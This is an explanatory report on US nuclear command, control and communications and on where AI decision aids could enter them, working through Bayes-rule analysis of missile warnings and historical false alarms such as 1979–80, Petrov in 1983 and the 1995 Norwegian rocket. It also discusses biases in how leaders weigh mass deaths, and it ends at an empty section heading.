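# Designing nuclear command processes around human cognitive limits and AI decision support

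## How a nuclear decision is made and where AI can enter it

Nuclear command means deciding whether to use nuclear weapons and ensuring that the forces carry out that decision and nothing else. In the United States, the decision belongs to the president alone. The president relies on nuclear command, control and communications (NC3), the people, procedures, sensors and links that a state uses to detect attack, decide on nuclear use, and send or withhold orders. NC3 includes satellites that spot missile launches and aircraft that relay orders to submarines. The Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2026), a briefing for Congress, repeats an estimate that the US has 250 separate NC3 systems. These systems developed piecemeal from the 1950s on, under two conflicting demands. A launch must always follow a presidential order, and must never happen without one or by accident. Cortino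 and Murphy (2026) describe these demands as an "always/never" requirement in *The United States' Nuclear Command, Control, and Communications (NC3) Operations*.

The people in this system judge evidence as everyone does, using heuristics, which are mental shortcuts that give a quick and usually adequate answer from little information. One example is trusting a source today because it was right last month. When shortcuts repeatedly fail in the same direction, psychologists call the pattern a cognitive bias, meaning a systematic, predictable departure from a stated standard of good reasoning. Officers who keep seeing hostile intent in ambiguous radar plots more often than the record supports have a bias, whereas an officer who misreads one plot has only made an error.

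Nuclear crises seem likely to bring out such biases. *Towards a better understanding of human bias in nuclear decision-making* (Pogrebna and Paul, 2026) points to the threat to national survival, the need to decide within minutes, partial evidence, steep hierarchies and growing dependence on automated systems. This list is informed opinion, drawn from a workshop of analysts, former military advisers and behavioural scientists. Nobody has measured these effects in a real nuclear emergency.

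A decision aid is software, usually AI in this report, that sorts evidence, assesses threats or suggests options while a person decides. How it could help or harm a president's decision depends on where it is used between the first signal and the final order. The American process is the best documented, although the war plans and the performance of the warning sensors remain secret.

### The clock

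Missiles launched from Russian territory would take around 30 minutes to reach the United States, according to a Congressional Research Service briefing on launch authority. Missiles from submarines closer to the coast might take half that. Incoming warheads could destroy American land-based missiles in their silos and, more important, the command system that carries the president's orders. A president who wants to use those forces before that happens must launch under attack, which means firing nuclear weapons after detecting an incoming attack but before it lands. Detection, assessment, discussion, decision and launch must fit inside the flight time. Some analysts estimate that the president would have less than ten minutes of that time.

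Taken at face value, those figures leave about twenty minutes for everything except the president's own thinking. A fifteen-minute flight is shorter than that, so either the other steps take less time or the option disappears. No public source reliably breaks the time down minute by minute, and no president has ever gone through the sequence under a real attack. The ten-minute figure is an analysts' estimate, not a measurement.

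A president does not have to fire in that window. Submarines at sea might survive an attack on US territory, and bombers can leave their bases early in a crisis, so retaliation can wait. Critics of prompt launch want to remove the option, because a president who could not fire quickly would have to wait for better information. Its defenders reply that the president can already choose to wait, that advisers would be unlikely to read ambiguous data as an all-out attack, and that having both choices strengthens deterrence. Admiral Richard Correll, who now heads US Strategic Command (STRATCOM), the command responsible for nuclear forces, sided with the defenders before his confirmation. In the Senate Armed Services Committee's *Advance Policy Questions for Vice Admiral Richard A. Correll, USN*, he opposed any reduction in the alert level of land-based missiles. Much of this dispute is about the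 psychological question of whether a person with a few minutes and a frightening briefing would actually wait.

### Detection

Infrared satellites provide the first warning of a missile launch. They pick up the heat of the rocket motor and can register a launch within minutes of liftoff, as Cortino and Murphy explain. Ground radars in Alaska, California, Massachusetts, Greenland and the United Kingdom then track the missile. The Space Force runs the satellites and many of the radars.

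Missile warning has long been partly automated. *Before the Warning Becomes a Crisis* (Agahi, 2026) describes the present systems as semi-automated, with machines detecting and tracking objects and human operators interpreting the results. Machine learning is still in development for this work. In 2024 the contractor Northrop Grumman was building software for the Space Force that uses an object's speed, shape and altitude to identify whether it is a missile, in order to reduce false tracks. Other uses have only been proposed so far, such as comparing the infrared signature of a suspected launch with those of known missiles, and scanning sensor readings for patterns that indicate faulty equipment.

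The largest recent step is the *Space Threat Intelligence Synthesis Engine* solicitation from the Pentagon's Defense Innovation Unit, with responses due on 24 September 2026. The unit sought AI software to combine video, satellite imagery, radar feeds and classified intelligence reports into one running picture of space and missile threats. It wanted results on screen within five seconds of the data's arrival, and preferably within two, and alerts with confidence scores, visible reasoning and a record of where each piece of data came from. The output also had to suit analysts who work through each alert, people who supervise a largely automatic process, and fully automated workflows.

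The solicitation does not mention nuclear command, and *Pentagon looks to AI to identify space and missile threats* (Peck, 2026) describes it as a missile-defense project. But some NC3 warning radars also serve missile defense, according to the Congressional Research Service. Correll told the Senate that STRATCOM and Space Command were working together on what Golden Dome, the planned national missile shield, requires, including the system that assesses nuclear attack. Space Systems Command, the Space Force's buying arm, wants AI tied into missile tracking and space-based interceptors, with a demonstration by 2028. Software bought to aim interceptors could therefore affect what nuclear commanders see, even if no one decided to put AI into nuclear command. This is an inference from the shared equipment, and no official has announced such a plan.

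### Interpretation

An apparent missile launch may be an attack, a test, a satellite launch or a sensor fault, and warning systems have produced false alarms. Officers at the North American Aerospace Defense Command, the joint US-Canadian warning organization, and at the other commands must say whether an attack on North America, or on American assets or allies, is under way. The network that supports them follows a rule called "dual phenomenology", which requires two independent sources that work by different physical principles, such as infrared satellites and radar. Sunlight that causes a false reading in an infrared sensor, for example, should not affect radar.

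The rule takes time because radar confirmation must wait until the missile enters a radar's view. AI's advocates would most like to shorten this delay and the minutes staff spend compiling reports. The five-second limit in the Pentagon's solicitation is less than one percent of a ten-minute decision, so faster computation saves little time unless it also shortens the human work of reading and comparing.

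Fusion also creates a risk of what engineers call common-cause failure, in which one fault causes errors in several apparently independent sensors or advisers. If one program takes in both the infrared and the radar data and passes on a single confidence score, a flaw in that program can distort both sources at once. An officer looking at the score could not tell whether it reflected agreement between two independent sources or only the program's interpretation of them. The solicitation requires a record of data sources, which would help here if officers had time to read it.

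Breaking Defense's *ChatNC3* describes a January 2025 public debate between two specialists over this stage. Sarah Mineiro, a former Pentagon official, argued that time spent working out what is happening leaves less time for judgment, so computers should do the pattern recognition and flight-path calculations. Paul Scharre, who had led the Pentagon group that wrote its policy on autonomous weapons, asked what anyone would train such a system on, since there has been no nuclear war to learn from.

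Both have a point, because they were talking about different tasks. Programs can learn what a missile looks like in flight from decades of tests and space launches, but there is no comparable record of how a nuclear attack begins, or of how its opening differs from an exercise, a warning shot or an accident. The models have become far more capable since that debate, but that record still doesn't exist. The Defense Innovation Unit looks favorably on bidders that can generate or use synthetic data. However, synthetic attacks reflect their designers' beliefs about how an enemy would behave, and nobody can check a "90 percent" confidence score against data from real attacks. Agahi makes a similar distinction between detecting a launch and judging whether it is a threat, since AI may do the first well and still lack the political and military context needed for the second.

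### Deliberation

If the warning holds up, the president joins an emergency conference call. According to the Congressional Research Service, the defense secretary, the chairman of the Joint Chiefs and other senior officers on the call describe the possible attack, give their assessment of it and lay out the options. The president may also consult allies. A military aide who is always nearby carries a satchel, the "football", which reportedly holds a book of prepared strike plans. The president can choose one of them or, if there is time, ask STRATCOM to prepare another. Michael Hayden, a former CIA director, said the system was "designed for speed and decisiveness. It's not designed to debate the decision."

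Officials have said for some years that they want decision aids for nuclear command, but they have published almost no detail. The Pentagon's 2022 review of nuclear policy listed "advanced decision support technology" among its planned improvements to NC3. General Anthony Cotton, then STRATCOM's commander, testified in March 2025 that the command would use AI to speed up decision-making while keeping it subordinate to human authority. His successor, Correll, has been a little more specific. GovCIO Media's *Stratcom Commander* reports that he told an intelligence conference that AI could flag signs of change long before a human analyst, and that decision-support and wargaming tools could quickly model missions for leaders. He also said that AI would not replace people in key decisions, and that the United States was "not where we need to be yet" in deploying new technology.

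According to the Exchange Monitor's *Nuclear Security & Deterrence Monitor Vol. 30 No. 31*, Correll opened STRATCOM's 2026 Deterrence Symposium and named NC3 modernization and AI integration among the Pentagon's concurrent efforts. This does not establish whether the AI will be integrated into NC3.

Outside observers disagree less than they seem to. In *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Command and Control*, Shanahan (2025), a retired Air Force general, found no evidence that any nuclear state intended to put AI directly into NC3 or its formal decision procedures. He also quotes Cotton's testimony, which is consistent with that finding only if "directly" is read narrowly. In *Nuclear Stability in the Age of AI*, Scharre and Depp (2026) judged in June that nuclear uses of AI were "clearly taking a back seat" at the Pentagon to planning, intelligence analysis, operations and office work,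 although some nuclear projects, such as AI for NC3 cybersecurity, continued. It is not publicly known whether the briefings prepared for a presidential conference already contain AI output.

### Authorization

Once the president decides, the remaining steps are mechanical by design. The president reads out codes from a card, nicknamed the "biscuit", which officers at the Pentagon use to verify his identity, not to judge whether the decision is wise. The order then goes to the Pentagon and STRATCOM, and commanders send coded Emergency Action Messages to missile crews, bombers and submarines.

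The president can order a nuclear strike without anyone else's agreement, and neither the military nor Congress can overrule the order. The chairman of the Joint Chiefs helps authenticate it and makes sure the president is fully informed, but is outside the chain of command. Officers must refuse an illegal order, but the Congressional Research Service expects doubts about legality to lead to consultation and a changed order more often than to refusal. The president's sole authority rests mostly on policy and habit. Knight-Boyle (2025), in *All the King's Weapons*, traces its first written form to a 1948 National Security Council paper and its latest reaffirmation to 2024. John F. Kennedy saw no logical reason for the arrangement: "History had given him this power." The physical safeguards can also depend on chance. After the 1981 attempt on Ronald Reagan's life, hospital staff threw away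 his clothes with the code card in them, and the FBI retrieved the card from the trash.

AI has its smallest visible role in the last step, carrying out the order. As of early 2025, this step still relied on spoken orders passing down a chain of human officers, and the nuclear command, control and communications (NC3) system had used floppy disks until 2019. In its defense authorization act for fiscal 2025, Congress declared that AI should not compromise the validation of messages from command authorities or the need for positive human action in carrying out a presidential decision. Government pledges of human control mostly concern this step, although most of the places where AI could enter the process come earlier.

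Britain's prime minister also decides alone, but Britain keeps its whole arsenal on submarines, with one always on patrol, so it has no silos to lose and little reason to launch while under attack. India's published 2003 doctrine gives the decision to a political council chaired by the prime minister and promises to use nuclear weapons only in retaliation. A council can provide the dissent that a lone leader lacks, though its members may instead defer to the most senior person. A state that plans to absorb a strike before responding can also believe a false warning for an hour without launching because of it. Much less is public about Russian and Chinese procedures and the software in their warning systems.

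### A choice over days

A nuclear war could begin in ways other than the ten-minute decision that dominates public discussion. Shanahan notes that leaders might have days or weeks to decide if a conventional war were going badly or an enemy had used a single nuclear weapon. The United States has never ruled out using nuclear weapons first, and that decision would not be limited by an incoming missile's flight time.

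The two situations strain judgment differently. Under attack, the hard part is deciding what an ambiguous signal means, because a few people must do it with no time to look for a second explanation. Participants in Pogrebna and Paul's workshop worried about worst-case thinking, which gives an improbable catastrophe more weight than its likelihood warrants. Over days, the evidence improves, but other weaknesses have time to develop. Groups settle on a shared view, juniors stop objecting, and leaders come to believe that they can raise and lower the pressure at will, which the workshop called the illusion of control. The workshop did not test this matching of particular biases to fast and slow decisions, but it is a reasonable guess from how the two differ.

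The only wartime use of nuclear weapons followed a slow decision. Harry Truman received a full briefing on the atomic bomb on 25 April 1945, more than three months before Hiroshima. In the memorandum he read that day, General Leslie Groves presented the bomb as a way to end the war sooner and wrote that the target "was always expected to be Japan". On 25 July the army issued the order to bomb, with the approval of the secretary of war and the army chief of staff. Knight-Boyle agrees with historians who think Truman inherited the decision more than he made it, but insists that he could have stopped it. Having months to decide did not help Truman much, because staff work had settled the question before it reached him. The parallel with today is loose, since no enemy could retaliate with nuclear weapons in 1945 and the president gained formal control over the weapons only later.

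Staff work is also where AI is spreading fastest. Scharre and Depp report that the Pentagon used it for intelligence analysis and planning in its 2026 operations in Iran. Shanahan thinks AI will almost certainly enter nuclear decisions indirectly, through intelligence systems, conventional forces and general-purpose language models, and warns that leaders may not know it is shaping their understanding of events. He wants analysts to disclose any use of generative AI in assessments that support nuclear planning. A president could read such a disclosure and send the analysis back during a week-long crisis, but Shanahan doubts that anyone would have time to ask about AI's role once missiles were in the air.

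## Judging whether a warning of attack is real

Officers who watch for missiles can raise a false alarm when there is no attack, or miss a real attack because no sensor picks it up or because they dismiss the warning. Adjusting a sensor usually makes one of these errors less likely and the other more likely. Infrared satellites detect rocket motors, but other things in the atmosphere and on the ground also set them off, so a sensor sensitive enough to catch every launch also picks up a great deal that is harmless.

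Senators Hart and Goldwater (1980), in *Recent False Alerts from the Nation's Missile Attack Warning System*, counted the conference calls that American command posts held to evaluate warning data from January 1979 to June 1980. There were 3,703 routine calls and another 147 about detections that might have threatened North America. Although none of the alarms was an attack, four led to a "threat assessment conference", which brings in senior officials such as the chairman of the Joint Chiefs. The last stage, a missile attack conference that includes the president, had never been held.

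### Base rates and Bayes' rule

The base rate is how likely an event is before anyone considers a particular piece of evidence. For nuclear attack it is very low, which affects how likely an alarm is to be real. In an invented example, officers work eight-hour watches, and an attack begins in 1 watch in 100,000, or about once in 91 years. Their sensor catches 99.9 percent of attacks and gives a false alarm in 1 in 1,000 watches without an attack, or about once a year.

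The alarm goes off. It is tempting to conclude that an attack is 99.9 percent likely, but that figure is the chance of an alarm given an attack. The officers need the chance of an attack given an alarm, and Bayes' rule converts one into the other:

P(attack | alarm) = P(alarm | attack) × P(attack) / P(alarm)

If a sensor detects 99.9 percent of attacks, gives a false alarm in 0.1 percent of watches without an attack, and an attack occurs in one watch in 100,000, the probability that an alarm is real is (0.999 × 0.00001) / (0.999 × 0.00001 + 0.001 × 0.99999), or about 1 percent. The denominator covers all alarms, real and false. In 100,000 watches there is about one attack, which the sensor almost certainly catches, and there are about 100 false alarms, so only about one alarm in 101 is real.

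Adding a second sensor helps much more than improving the first. If machine learning cut the satellite's false alarms to a tenth, an alarm would still be real only about 9 percent of the time. Suppose instead that a radar is added with the same error rates as the satellite, and that the two sensors' errors are independent. Both would give a false alarm in the same watch only once in a million watches. In 100,000 watches, there would be an average of one real double alarm and 0.1 false ones, so a double alarm would be real about 91 percent of the time.

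The starting estimate of 1 in 100,000 is the least reliable number in this calculation. No country has ever launched a nuclear missile attack, so the estimate is a political judgment that changes with the news. If officers believed during a crisis that the chance was 1 in 1,000, a single alarm from the same sensor would raise their estimate to 50 percent. They would be right to take the alarm more seriously if the crisis really had made an attack a hundred times likelier, but fear can also raise their starting estimate.

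### When two sensors count as one

The jump to 91 percent holds only if the two sensors' false alarms are independent. Suppose a shared fault, called a common-cause failure, sets off both sensors in 1 watch in 10,000, which is rarer than either sensor's own false alarms. Then 100,000 watches contain about ten false double alarms for every real one, and the chance that a double alarm is real falls to about 9 percent. With this fault, the two sensors together are about as informative as one sensor with a false-alarm rate of 1 in 10,000.

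A program that merges satellite and radar data can show both sources reporting an attack that isn't happening, even when both sensors are working. If the program makes this error once in 10,000 watches, then when an officer sees the two sources agree, the probability that the attack is real is only 9 percent. At one error in a million watches, the probability rises to 83 percent. To show by testing that the program is that reliable, engineers would need to run about three million trial watches under realistic conditions without a single error.

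Depp and Scharre (2024), in *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Stability*, ask whether the United States should require two independent AI systems for nuclear applications, with different algorithms and training data. This would protect against a flaw in one model, but not against a corrupted feed that both models read, or against simulated attacks in both sets of training data that reflect the same mistaken idea of how a war would start. A simpler safeguard is to display the unmerged readings beside the merged picture, so that people can notice when the readings disagree.

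### How sure is sure enough

Even a trustworthy 91 percent does not settle whether to launch. Let p be the chance that the attack is real, F the cost of launching at a false alarm, and M the cost of holding fire during a real attack. Launching has the lower expected cost only if

p × M > (1 − p) × F, which is the same as p / (1 − p) > F / M.

The rule is to launch only if the odds that an attack is real exceed the harm of a false launch divided by the harm of a missed attack. If a false launch is ten times as harmful as a missed attack, the odds must be better than ten to one. The two independent sensors in the example give odds of 9.98 to one, just short of this threshold. With the shared fault, the odds are about one to ten.

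M, the loss from not launching during a real attack, includes only what a prompt launch would have saved, chiefly the use of missiles that would otherwise be destroyed in their silos. It excludes the destruction caused by the incoming warheads, because launching does not stop them. A country whose submarines can still retaliate a week later loses less by waiting, so it should demand more evidence before it fires. F, the loss from launching on a false alarm, includes the harm of starting a nuclear war.

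Worst-case thinking can distort either side of the rule, because a leader who keeps picturing the catastrophe may overestimate p or set M so high that nothing else counts. If M is a hundred times F, the threshold drops to about 1 percent, and a single unconfirmed alarm nearly reaches it. If M is unlimited, any alarm meets the threshold. This reasoning overlooks that the worst case of a mistaken launch is also nuclear war.

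Time pressure lowers the threshold for firing even for someone who reasons perfectly. After the first satellite alarm, the leader can wait for the radar. If the radar confirms the attack, the chance that it is real rises from 1 percent to 91 percent. If the radar shows nothing when it should, the chance falls to about 1 in 100,000. A leader who fires early acts without that information, so while waiting carries little risk, the leader should require odds far higher than F / M. When the window for launching under attack is about to close, waiting means giving up the option, and the threshold falls to F / M. This is a reason to give leaders more time, even apart from the effects of stress.

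The rule also explains why commanders take some precautions on very weak evidence. Having bomber crews start their engines does little harm and is easy to reverse, so a low threshold makes sense unless an adversary sees the preparations and mistakes them for the start of an attack.

### The American alarms of 1979 and 1980

At four in the morning on 3 October 1979, the Pentagon's command center put Colonel William Odom, military assistant to President Carter's national security adviser, Zbigniew Brzezinski, on a threat assessment call. One of three West Coast radars had picked up what looked like a submarine-launched missile that would land off Oregon. In *SIOP Changes and Tactical Warning*, Odom (1979) told Brzezinski that it was chilling to hear officers repeat "we have high confidence in the system" with four or five minutes left. Technically, the duty officer should have opened a more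 urgent call to Brzezinski, the defense secretary and a senior general. He held off because no second radar confirmed the track and the predicted time of impact was passing.

According to Hart and Goldwater, the radar had found a spent rocket body about to fall out of orbit, not a missile. The confidence was partly justified, since the radar had detected a real object.

A far larger alarm followed on 9 November, when software that simulated a Soviet attack got into the live warning display at NORAD, the North American Aerospace Defense Command. The simulated attack also appeared at the Pentagon and at Strategic Air Command (SAC), which controlled the bombers and land-based missiles. Ten fighters and the president's airborne command post took off, without the president on board. The National Security Archive's *The 3 A.M. Phone Call* (2012), a collection of declassified records, quotes Robert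 Gates, a later CIA director, who said Brzezinski had told him what happened that night. By this account, Odom woke Brzezinski at three in the morning to report 250 missiles, then called back to say 2,200. Brzezinski was a minute away from calling Carter when Odom called again to say that the other warning systems showed no launches.

That check against other systems seems to have ended the alarm, but much else in the story is uncertain. PBS's *False Alarms in the Nuclear Age* puts the start of the alarm shortly before 9 a.m., which doesn't match a call at three in any American time zone. A later posting by the National Security Archive puts the number of missiles on the screens at 1,400. Gates was retelling another man's memory, and the hour of the call better fits the alarm of the following June, so his account may mix the two events. The cause is also uncertain. Reporters heard that someone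 had loaded the wrong tape, while GAO's *NORAD's Missile Warning System* (1981) stated that test data had inadvertently entered the live computers. But after a four-month investigation, NORAD's commander, Hartinger (1980), reported that his staff could not reproduce the failure, and left open whether a person, a computer or both had caused it.

The best-documented false alarm began at about 2:26 a.m. on 3 June 1980, when a display at Strategic Air Command (SAC) showed two submarine-launched missiles, then 200. In less than two minutes, SAC had ordered its crews to go to their aircraft and start the engines. *False Missile Alert* (1980), a memo from Defense Secretary Harold Brown to President Carter, reports that SAC's screen showed 2,020 missiles after six minutes. After twelve minutes, the Pentagon's screen showed 200, and soon afterwards 220 land-based missiles that had supposedly already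 landed. The threat assessment conference ended 32 minutes after the first false reading.

Investigators blamed a faulty circuit in the equipment that formatted NORAD's messages. To check that the lines were working, NORAD constantly sent the other command posts a blank attack warning, with zeros where the number of missiles would go. The circuit randomly replaced some of the zeros with twos. NORAD's own display received its data by another route, so officers there saw nothing wrong and could not see what they were sending out.

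According to Hart and Goldwater, all the command posts concluded within minutes that the data were false, for three reasons: no sensor had detected a missile, the numbers followed no pattern that a real attack would produce, and the posts were getting different numbers. Brown added that the raw sensor indications appeared on the same boards as the computer's output, so the duty officers could see from the beginning that the two did not match. This matters for AI because a single merged picture, sent identically to every post, would have removed both the mismatch on the boards and the disagreement between posts.

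NORAD then ran the same equipment again to find the fault, and the false missile warnings recurred on 6 June. A program change meant to catch a repeat did not do so at once, and SAC crews started their engines again. Afterwards, NORAD replaced the blank warnings with ordinary test messages and installed a display of its outgoing traffic. SAC's duty officer had been under orders to alert the crews at any sign of attack, but now, under most conditions, had to compare NORAD's figures with the direct sensor data first. The Air Force also spent $16 million on a separate test site to keep simulations off live warning computers.

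The records conflict even here. GAO lists a threat assessment conference on 6 June, while Brown's memo mentions only the lower-level call. Brown also told Carter that NORAD could not get the suspect circuit to fail again in tests. It is hard to see why the duty officer called a threat assessment conference on 3 June if everyone already knew the data were wrong. Hart and Goldwater say the purpose was to end the incident and make sure all parties knew there was no threat. But calling the conference set off further procedures, and the Pacific Command's airborne command post took off after NORAD had confirmed there was no threat.

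The larger dispute is about what the episode proves. The senators thought the whole system had worked, because people caught the machine's mistake, and Brown put his trust in "human safeguards". Scott Sagan, a Stanford political scientist whom the Archive cites, thought this complacent, because the same false warnings could have been more dangerous during a Soviet missile test or a serious crisis. The invented figures support his point. If a crisis raises the prior probability of an attack to 1 in 1,000, the double alarm with a shared fault is real 91 percent of the time instead of 9, and officers would have much less reason to wait for an explanation.

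### Petrov's five missiles

Shortly after midnight on 26 September 1983, a new Soviet satellite system signaled the launch of one American missile, then four more. Lieutenant Colonel Stanislav Petrov, who commanded the bunker where such warnings were validated, judged the alarm false.

Forden, Podvig and Postol (2000) reconstructed the probable cause in *False alarm, nuclear danger*. The satellite was watching a missile field in Montana at a shallow angle, so that the atmosphere would absorb stray sunlight. That night, near the equinox, the sun, the missile field and the satellite lined up, and high clouds probably reflected sunlight into the sensor. As more clouds caught the light, the count rose to five. All five detections came from the same sun at the same angle, so they were not independent evidence. The following year, the Soviet Union apparently began using another satellite to watch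 the American fields from a very different direction, which provided an independent check that a second satellite on the same line of sight could not.

Petrov's main reason for doubting the warning was that nobody starts a nuclear war with five missiles. This is sound Bayesian reasoning if a real first strike would almost certainly be much larger, because a warning of only five missiles is then far more likely to come from a fault. He also distrusted the new satellites, and Physics Today's *Nuclear false alarm* notes that ground radar showed nothing unusual. The radar evidence was weak at first, because radar would not have picked up the missiles until some minutes later.

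In later interviews Petrov also spoke of a "funny feeling" in his gut. It is unclear how much depended on him, though popular accounts call him the man who saved the world. Forden and colleagues think the warnings may have gone automatically to the General Staff, which seems to have been calling Petrov for more information. Pavel Podvig, one of those colleagues, has since said that Russia's standard procedure is to wait for actual nuclear explosions on its territory. If that was also true in 1983, a different answer from Petrov would have made the night more dangerous but might not have started a war. Petrov believed that the investigators afterwards tried to make him a scapegoat for equipment that had gone into service too soon.

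### The Norwegian rocket

On 25 January 1995, Russian radars detected a rocket rising from the Norwegian coast. It carried instruments to study the northern lights, but its flight resembled that of an American Trident submarine missile. Some Russian planners feared that an attack might begin with a single warhead exploding at high altitude to blind their radars. An officer who followed Petrov's rule that a warning of only a few missiles is probably false might have dismissed a real attack of this kind.

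A few more minutes of tracking resolved the alarm by showing that the rocket was heading away from Russia. A phone call could have prevented the alarm. Norway had announced the launch to more than 30 countries, including Russia, but the notice did not reach the radar operators.

Almost everything else is in dispute, as the accounts collected in Russia Matters' *This Week in History* (2020) show, so the one alarm that may have put a launch decision before a head of state has the poorest record. Boris Yeltsin said he had used his nuclear briefcase for the first time, and had followed the rocket with his generals "from beginning to end". Peter Pry, a former CIA officer, called it the most dangerous moment of the nuclear missile age. Nikolai Sokov, a former Russian diplomat, wrote that the alert went automatically up to the briefcase and was over in minutes. Podvig doubts that the alert reached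 Yeltsin that day, and finds it plausible that officials staged the briefcase scene for him the day after. There were motives for exaggerating, since Russia's army was struggling in Chechnya and the forces that ran the warning system were trying to fend off a takeover by the missile forces. PONARS Eurasia's *Reducing the Risk of Accidental Launch* adds that the details have never been officially disclosed.

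Scholars have drawn opposite conclusions from such cases. Tertrais (2017), in *“On the brink”—really?*, examined 37 alleged nuclear crises and 12 technical incidents and judged that they ranged from "not-so-close" to "very distant". Chatham House's *Too Close for Comfort* found that the world had been lucky, and that individuals had several times averted disaster by disobeying protocol. The false alarms fit either reading. People caught the errors by checking the warnings against other evidence or waiting for more, which favors Tertrais. But none of these alarms came during a war or a direct confrontation, when taking time to check would have been hardest to justify.

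### Software that looks for a false alarm

*A Different Use for Artificial Intelligence in Nuclear Weapons Command and Control* (Sankaran, 2019) proposes using AI to double-check warnings of attack. Sankaran argues that satellites and radar already process warnings so quickly that AI can add only a little speed, but that they don't resolve the fear of starting a nuclear war by mistake in a system where the top decision-maker does little more than endorse the sensor data. He wants software that would search for evidence that an alert is false when people most fear that it is real. Engineers would train it on past false alerts and warning failures so that it could quickly compare a new alert with them, and it would also consider evidence beyond the technical data.

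His models are Petrov and Leonard Perroots, an American general who decided not to raise readiness in 1983 when parts of the Soviet forces went on unusual alert during a NATO exercise. Petrov faced a false alarm, but the Soviet alert that Perroots declined to answer was real, so a program that had learned to recognize false alarms would not have found one. Perroots showed restraint, and a presidential advisory board later called his decision "fortuitous, if ill-informed".

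The first serious problem is the lack of real attacks to train on. A program that always answered "false alarm" would have been right in all 3,850 cases that Hart and Goldwater counted, but it would miss any real attack. Applying Bayes' rule requires knowing how often a given pattern appears in false alarms and how often it appears in attacks, and historical data exist only for false alarms. Even those data include few serious cases. The serious false alarms came from a falling rocket body, test software, a circuit, sunlight and a research rocket, and the next may come from something else. GAO accepted in 1981 that no system can cover all exceptions. Horowitz, Scharre and Velez-Green (2019) wrote in *A Stable Nuclear Future?* that the rule-based automation of the time often performed poorly in novel situations.

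Suppose a program correctly labels 90 percent of false alarms, and two independent sensors have put the chance of attack at 91 percent. If the program mislabels 1 real attack in 100 as a false alarm, a "false alarm" label lowers the chance of attack to 10 percent. If it mislabels 1 in 10, the chance is still 53 percent. A leader who regards a false launch as ten times worse than a missed attack would hold fire in both cases, even though an attack is more likely than not in the second. Nobody has the data to determine which of these error rates a given program has.

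Software meant to encourage restraint could also remove the last doubt before a mistaken launch. If the program finds no fault, people who believe the 90 percent figure will go from 91 percent to 99 percent sure of an attack. But if the fault is of a new kind that the program would catch only one time in ten, they should be no more than 92 percent sure. Such a mistake is particularly likely if automation bias leads people to treat the lack of a fault report as confirmation that the sensors are working.

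An enemy who knew which faults the program looked for could also imitate one, so that a real attack might be dismissed as a false alarm. Hart and Goldwater worried in 1980 about a real attack that came after a run of stray, erroneous data, and Brown was determined that repeated false alarms should not cause a real warning to be ignored. Horowitz and colleagues warn that carefully constructed inputs can make neural networks misread false data with high confidence.

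Dismissing a real attack as a false alarm is least dangerous for a country whose forces can survive a first strike, because it can still retaliate after the explosions confirm the attack. The proposal therefore suits such a country better than one that plans to launch under attack, although the latter needs it more.

Software would avoid much of this trouble if it looked for particular faults and reported exactly what it found, instead of judging whether a warning is false. For example, it could report that two command posts are receiving different numbers, or that the sun is in line with the satellite and the missile field. Depp and Scharre make a similar point about wording, preferring an alert that reads "fueling" to one that reads "preparing to launch" when the software has detected only fueling. Engineers can test such checks by creating the faults on purpose, without any data from real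 attacks. These checks could have exposed the bad circuit in 1980 and the sunlight in 1983, but they would have missed the Norwegian rocket unless someone had also given the software the launch notice that never reached the radar crews.

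## How leaders weigh deaths and how the option menu changes the choice

The rule for when to launch has to assign a value to the harm of each mistake, and most of that harm is deaths. People judge large numbers of deaths badly. Their judgment also shifts with the option menu (the actions that advisers present to a decision-maker), including how the options are worded and ordered and which ones are left out. The evidence comes from people who imagined a war while answering a survey or wearing a headset. Most of it concerns choices that a president could make over days, such as whether to use a nuclear weapon in a conventional war, so it is a weaker guide to launching under attack, when the president would have ten minutes to decide.

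### Four distortions of one decision

Suppose a president is fighting a ground war that the United States will win, but only after 20,000 more Americans die. Advisers offer a nuclear strike on an enemy city that would end the war at once and kill 100,000 civilians.

Psychic numbing is the weakening of feeling for each victim as the number of victims grows. If advisers raise their estimate from 100,000 dead to 2 million, a numbed president feels hardly any worse about the strike. *The Risk of Relying on Cooler Heads to Prevail in Nuclear War* (Post, Slovic and McDermott, 2026) describes a thought experiment in which a president must kill one civilian in the Situation Room to get the launch codes. The president would find that more visceral than the prospect of killing millions of equally innocent people.

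The prominence effect is the tendency to base a choice on the most easily defended goal and neglect other goals that the chooser says matter. The president may care about foreign civilians, and even feel the horror of 2 million deaths, but still consider only the safety of American troops when deciding because that is the easiest to defend. Slovic (2023), a psychologist at the University of Oregon, calls national security the most defensible value for governments. He argues that strongly held humanitarian values tend to decline or collapse when they conflict with it.

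Under the affect heuristic, people judge risks and benefits by their immediate feelings. A president enraged by the attack that started the war may rate the strike as safer and more useful than a calm president would after the same briefing.

The decoy effect occurs when an inferior option makes a similar but better one more attractive. The advisers might add a second strike that achieves the same military result but kills 2 million people. The president would never order it, but it makes the first strike look moderate. Scientific American's *In Deciding to Launch a Nuclear Strike, Humans Are Shockingly Suggestible* (2025) gives the example of a cinema that sells medium popcorn at $7.50 mainly to make the large at $8 look like a good deal.

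The number of deaths, the need to justify the choice, the president's mood, and the list of options can each lead to the same order to strike, so the order alone is not enough to identify the cause. To separate their effects, an experimenter has to change one factor at a time.

### Why each further death counts for less

Psychologists usually explain numbing with a curve from prospect theory, which Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky published in 1979. In this theory, people judge an outcome as a gain or a loss from some starting point. The curve is steep near zero and flattens as the numbers grow, because each further unit of gain or loss adds less feeling than the one before.

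A square root has roughly this shape and makes the arithmetic easy, although nobody has shown that feelings about deaths follow it exactly:

felt loss = √(number of deaths)

On this curve, 100,000 deaths produce a felt loss of 316 and 2 million produce 1,414, so twenty times as many deaths feel about four and a half times as bad. The first death adds 1 to the felt loss, while the hundred-thousandth adds less than 0.002.

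The curve also implies that saving the same number of people feels more valuable when it brings the toll to zero. Cutting expected deaths from 8,000 to zero reduces the felt loss by 89, while cutting them from 20,000 to 12,000 reduces it by only 32.

A flattening curve makes sense for money, because the millionth dollar matters less to its owner than the first. It is harder to defend for deaths, since the last victim loses as much as the first. Slovic thinks people's feeling for the victims sometimes weakens as the death toll rises, rather than just growing more slowly. Slovic and Lin (2020) attribute such failures to fast, intuitive reactions that helped people survive in caves but may be the worst way to make nuclear decisions.

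### The Iran war experiments

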